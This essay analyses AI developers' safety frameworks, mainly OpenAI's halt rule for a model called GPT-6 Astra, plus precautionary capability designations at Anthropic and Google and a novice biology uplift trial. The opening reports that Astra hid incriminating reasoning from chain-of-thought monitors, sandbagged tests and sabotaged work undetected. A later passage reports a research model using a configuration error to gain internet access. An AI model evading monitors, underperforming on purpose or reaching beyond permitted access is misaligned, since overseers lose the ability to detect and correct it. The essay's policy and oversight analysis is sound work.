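OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in one of the protections it relies on. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out while it works. According to OpenAI's release post, Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stressed that these tests were mostly artificial and that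 Astra generally broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

OpenAI deserves credit for that disclosure, which also shows why a published standard would have been useful. OpenAI requires the safeguards for a Critical model to detect misconduct quickly, but the first such model was harder to monitor than the one before it. Without a required level of detection, readers have to take the company's word that the remaining protection was sufficient.

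### Whether OpenAI broke the halt rule

The argument that OpenAI broke its rule starts with the company's own description of its practice, which was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If OpenAI had done so fully with Astra, the halt would have applied from 7 August until it had a Critical standard. The company continued to train and test Astra without showing that it had one. It then released the model without the framework update it had expected to make first.

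OpenAI could answer each of these points from the text. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August the company had found only that Astra might have. The framework requires the standard to be specified, but not published. The new security requirements already existed in some form on 7 August, because OpenAI was pausing work that did not meet them. OpenAI "expected" the update but did not promise it.

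OpenAI probably complied with the wording of the rule, mostly because the rule is so easy to satisfy. In its four posts between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI does not mention the halt or say when it specified the Critical standard, so outsiders cannot check whether a written standard came before the work it was supposed to govern.

This may matter more because SB 53 binds OpenAI to its published framework. If the Critical standard exists only inside the company, the published rule refers to a standard the public cannot see. It is unclear whether the law requires more.

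The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan reported in February and OpenAI disputed, concerned a single launch, but the state's November lawsuit is broader. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Those charges concern how OpenAI contained its models, and could hurt the company much more than a dispute over the word "specified".

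Early reactions to the August pauses were more favourable. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She takes "pacing" to mean that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Axios also quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. He thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left.

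If Freedman is right, OpenAI had a reason to slow down that did not depend on its framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did appeal to an earlier promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, but the promise he described is much more general than the halt rule. He also said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which would have worried the company even if Astra had been no better at hacking than its predecessor.

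### What has happened to the framework since

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it judged Astra under the existing version, from April 2025. Its 1 September post still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the announcement of that version. OpenAI has since described new practices that may become part of a revised version.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described such rigour as a goal and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

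By 18 November OpenAI had put some of this into effect. It wrote that it had introduced safety cases alongside its safety reviews at each stage, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework requires that group to review the test results of every covered model, so the new wording could weaken this check if it went into the revised text.

The halt rule has not clearly changed. OpenAI's post of 18 November describes how the company manages risk in practice, and OpenAI does not present it as a new version of the framework. Until OpenAI publishes a new version, the 2025 wording appears to still apply, including the Critical rows, which do not refer to a standard.

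The new practices could make the halt rule less important. Under the old rule, work continues until OpenAI finds that a model is Critical. If every frontier run needs a safety case, work needs approval to proceed, and OpenAI does not first have to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. A central system can stop a task within 35 seconds, and if that system fails, all requests to frontier research models are blocked until it works again.

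This is a stricter default than the one in the 2025 framework, though its effect depends largely on what OpenAI accepts as a safety case. ITPro reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its internal systems, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI has also stopped work since August without relying on a capability threshold. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. Later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Astra line continued after these decisions, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

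At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a common rule that would require developers to demonstrate safeguards before each new threshold. This would be stricter than OpenAI's own halt rule, which applies after a model has crossed the threshold and requires only a specification. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The company acknowledged that its September pause had hurt its competitive position.

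### A designation before the safeguards were finished

OpenAI's handling of Astra counts against the weak form of the readiness thesis, which predicts that the company would have been slow to treat the model as possibly Critical. The new safeguards were unfinished, the tier had the harshest fallback in the framework, and the results were only a few days old. OpenAI could have ordered more research, which its framework allows, and said nothing until that research was finished, but it announced its doubt the next morning and stopped work that fell short of its new requirements. Anthropic's safeguards against misuse were ready when it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, whereas OpenAI acted on its doubt about Astra when doing so would delay its work.

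However, the Hugging Face attack had made designating Astra cheaper. In the illustrative calculation, unbuilt safeguards cost 32, and testing first is cheaper when the safeguards would cost more than about 8.3. If the attack had already forced OpenAI to spend 24 of the 32, designating Astra would have cost only another 8, slightly less than the expected cost of 8.2 for testing first. The figures are invented, but they show how a company with unfinished safeguards could designate a model at once and still be choosing the cheaper option.

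The attack also makes the case less useful as a test of the halt rule, because OpenAI wrote much of its stricter security standard in the weeks that followed. Without that work, it might have had no requirements to apply on 7 August, and would then have had to choose between a real halt and a lenient reading of the tests.

OpenAI's preparations give weaker support to the case for the clauses. In the nearly 16 months between publishing the framework and doubting that Astra was below Critical, OpenAI did not update the text to say what a Critical model would need. It had improved its protections against misuse with each model since February. But its monitoring of models inside the company, which it had acknowledged in February was inadequate, still had large gaps in July. An attack by its own agents led it to close those gaps faster than the prospect of the Critical tier had.

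The case also weakens the strong form of the claim, that the clause never imposes a large burden. OpenAI extended its monitoring, stopped Astra workloads and delayed a major release, and it attributed at least part of this to the Critical finding. It did this while Anthropic was arguing that its own models did not need a pause, and it did not invoke the marginal-risk clause in its posts. Holden Karnofsky had not expected a leading company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. But a slowdown of a few weeks may not count as significant, and the policy was only one of the reasons for it. The case therefore does not refute the strong form, because it is not a clear example of burdensome compliance.

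The halt gives the strong form some support. It was the most demanding promise in OpenAI's framework, and with its first Critical model the company neither fully kept it nor openly broke it. The rule allowed this because OpenAI could decide what the missing standard was and when it had been written.

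## Whether a precautionary designation replaces a finding

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it treated the model as ASL-3 without having found that it crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and it had not done so. A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had, and wondered whether the lack of a finding meant that the company had technically kept its promise.

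On a narrow reading, Anthropic had not broken its promise to define the next tier, because it had never established that it had reached ASL-3. The question mattered little by then, since the company had already withdrawn the promise. But its policy also said that if it could not show a model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had surpassed it. Taken literally, that triggers every duty that comes with surpassing the threshold, including any duty to define the next tier. Anthropic's labels added to the confusion. Since October 2024 it had used them for sets of safeguards, and in that sense Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model regardless of its capabilities.

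The commenter's point applies to other developers too. A precautionary designation gives a model the higher tier's safeguards, but a framework may attach other duties only to a finding. A finding also commits the company to a claim about its product that later evidence could prove wrong. The objection to precautionary designations is that they let a developer avoid both the duties and the claim by saying "we treat it as dangerous" instead of "it is dangerous".

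### Protection before proof

Developers have a good reason to designate a model as higher-tier before they know what it can do. If they waited for proof, the model would either stay unreleased or run without the stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave a version of this argument for Opus 4.

The purpose of the thresholds also supports leaving the question open. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) ten days before the Opus 4 launch. It describes a threshold that the forum's members broadly share, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to make biological weapons. Because information alone may not be enough to build a weapon, the forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. A developer that has added safeguards could say that the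 threshold has served that purpose.

Proof also takes a long time to produce. The best public evidence on how these models affect novices' work in a real laboratory comes from a trial that began a month after the Opus 4 launch. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 18 February 2026, almost nine months after the launch. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

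### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Everyone could use the internet. One group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 people could not use any language models. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without guidance and chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

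The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

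The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further through most of the intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the core sequence has the same upper end, but it covers the whole sequence rather than a single task.

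To show that a model had crossed the threshold, a trial would have to show that the model helped significantly. Both intervals extend below 1, so the trial does not establish that the models helped at all with the core sequence or with a typical task. It could show that no model had crossed only if the upper ends of the intervals were below the smallest uplift that counts as significant, and developers have not agreed on that number. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous and that each company has to use its own judgment.

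In a different kind of test, a planning trial with Opus 4, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable, and 2.62 is slightly below that. But that trial compared grades for written plans, and a ratio that is acceptable between grades may not be acceptable between people who can produce a virus and people who can't.

The trial was also too small for the success rates the researchers observed. They had planned for about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard approximation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require roughly 250 to 320 people in each group, three to four times as many as this trial had, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

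Even a clear result would have been hard to apply to a particular model, because participants could switch between models, including Opus 4, which Anthropic had designated, and o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. Their task was easier than an attacker's in that the organisers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some steps, but harder in that they had only 156 hours, while Anthropic's threshold assumes up to a year of work. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis, so determined attackers might get more out of the same systems.

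The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and the latest one they could use, Claude Opus 4.1, came out four days before the study ended. The results are therefore not direct evidence about 2026 models. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating them as an estimate of the worst case.

These arguments support designating a model as a precaution on launch day. They give less support for leaving the question open for years, because a developer can protect the model first and decide later whether it has crossed the threshold. The developer could make that finding without a perfect trial by publishing its estimate of the probability that the model has crossed, along with the evidence that would change its mind.

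### What an open question costs

If a developer never says whether a model crossed a threshold, it is hard to tell how well the developer's tests work. A later trial can contradict a finding, but "we could not rule it out" describes only the evidence the company had at the time, so the trial can't show it was wrong. After several such designations, nobody can say how many were false alarms.

A defender could answer, largely correctly, that researchers can check tests in general without any finding. The laboratory trial did this to some extent. Models that outscored experts on biology benchmarks gave novices modest help at best, and the participants found YouTube more useful than any single model. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the group with models to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. But each developer sets its own danger thresholds,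 and only the developer can say whether such results should change them.

Another drawback is that nobody knows what would justify removing the safeguards. Anthropic kept the option of removing the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 but did not say in its announcement what evidence would be enough. The industry has no shared standard either, since according to the Frontier Model Forum it remains unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. While the safeguards stay in place, the classifiers block some legitimate questions from biologists. These problems are probably minor for a leading model, because a stronger one replaces it within months and has to justify its own safeguards. They could matter more for a cheap model that stays in use for a long time.

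The next tier is also harder to judge if the developer has not determined whether its models meet the current one. When OpenAI compared its open-weight models with o3, doubt about o3 carried over to the new models. The choice of baseline can have the same effect. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic and OpenAI measure a model's help against the resources of a fixed year, while Amazon and Meta compare it with what is currently available. If that includes last year's language models, a developer may be comparing a new model with an old one whose own danger nobody determined.

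Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing for the next tier directly. The higher weapons thresholds mostly concern help for experts or state programmes, and a developer can study that without knowing exactly how much an earlier model helped novices. The problem remains when the argument for clearing a model depends on its similarity to an earlier one.

The last drawback concerns governments. In February 2025, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, said it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model had reached a critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold, and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps this condition. The condition is not met if Google merely cannot rule out that a model has reached such a level. It is also not met if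 a model has reached the level but has adequate safeguards, so a finding alone would not oblige Google to tell anyone.

Governments also have other sources of information. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access process, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Officials who can test a model themselves probably learn more from that than from a developer's label. Legislators, and governments without such access, have to rely more on what companies publish, so a vague designation is a real loss for them.

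### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has a formal status for models that are close to a critical level. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold for them. Under its 2025 framework, an alert means that a model may reach a critical level before the company runs the evaluations again. It does not imply that the model may already have reached that level.

Under the 2026 framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may instead change the alert threshold. Changing the threshold is reasonable if the old alert went off too early, but it also lets the company end an alert without doing anything to the model.

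Google's Gemini models have stayed in this position on cybersecurity through several releases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025, but Google determined that it had not reached the critical level. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro also reached the alert threshold, solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 more realistic ones that require a complete attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, so Google concluded that it was below the critical level and kept its safeguards in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result, according to the excerpt from its model card on ConductAtlas.

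In these cases Google still made a finding. It stated that each model was below the critical level and reported the test that decided this, so an outsider who got the model to complete such an attack could challenge the conclusion. OpenAI's reviews can also end in a finding either way or in more research, but OpenAI has no published status like Google's alert for a model it has cleared but still considers close to the threshold.

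Google also has a separate status, "cannot rule out being at the CCL," for models that may have reached a critical capability level (CCL), and it applies safeguards accordingly. This is much the same as a precautionary designation at Anthropic or OpenAI. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes the practice. The 2026 framework's summary of when Google accepts a model's risk covers models that have reached a level and models that have not, but does not mention models for which Google cannot rule it out.

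The 2026 framework also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover significant harm below the severe harm of the critical levels. One is for models that could evade human oversight. A model reaches it if its abilities mean that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Because the doubt is part of the definition, Google can truthfully say that a model has reached the level once it has this doubt, and it must then assess the risk periodically. A developer that writes its thresholds this way can make a finding and take precautions at the same time, though readers learn less about the model from the finding.

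### Designations that developers later settled

Google left one designation open and settled it within about three months. On 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which covers a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems. The model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave real help at some stages of some routes to harm. Google wrote that it needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

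Google released the model with additional safeguards, including monitoring for misuse and limits on abusive accounts, and wrote an internal safety case for them. Google's security against model theft already met the framework's requirement for the critical level. Google did not publish details of the attacks it had considered, to avoid helping anyone carry them out.

In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think was at the critical level, but that its "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Google did not describe the analysis there. By then, it had also changed the definition of the critical level. In August, the level required a substantial increase in a low-resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, but since September it has required additional expected harm on a severe scale from attackers with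 low to medium resources. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment.

The new definition is broader because it covers better-equipped attackers, but it could be harder to meet because it also depends on how much harm would actually follow. The results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the change mattered. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about as well on a virology test, yet Google placed it below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Google said the updated framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. Its specialists also found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and lacked the detail an attacker would need. It is unclear how much of the decision on Deep Think came from new evidence about the model and how much from the change in definition.

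Google deserves credit for returning to the question, since it either gained no freedom to drop its safeguards or did not use that freedom. It continued to apply safeguards against these weapons to Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. In assessing that model, it also considered preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial, run by Panoplia Laboratories, that had tested an earlier Gemini model among others. Evidence of this kind could settle a designation, but Google did not give the figures.

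OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra in the other direction, taking 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a finding that the model was Critical. It published much more of its evidence than Google had, including the attacks that Astra completed. The two cases show that developers can settle these questions within a few months when they choose to, at least where the evidence is strong or the threshold has moved. The Astra finding is the more credible of the two because it was less convenient for the company that made it.

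Anthropic came closer to a finding with Claude Mythos Preview. Because that model is far more capable than Opus 4, this does not settle whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 a year earlier. It does make the question less pressing, as would happen with any designation a developer left open long enough.

Google has again used open wording. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the latest model, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model's safety summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately, so Google can now make a definite finding at the lower level while leaving the critical level undecided.
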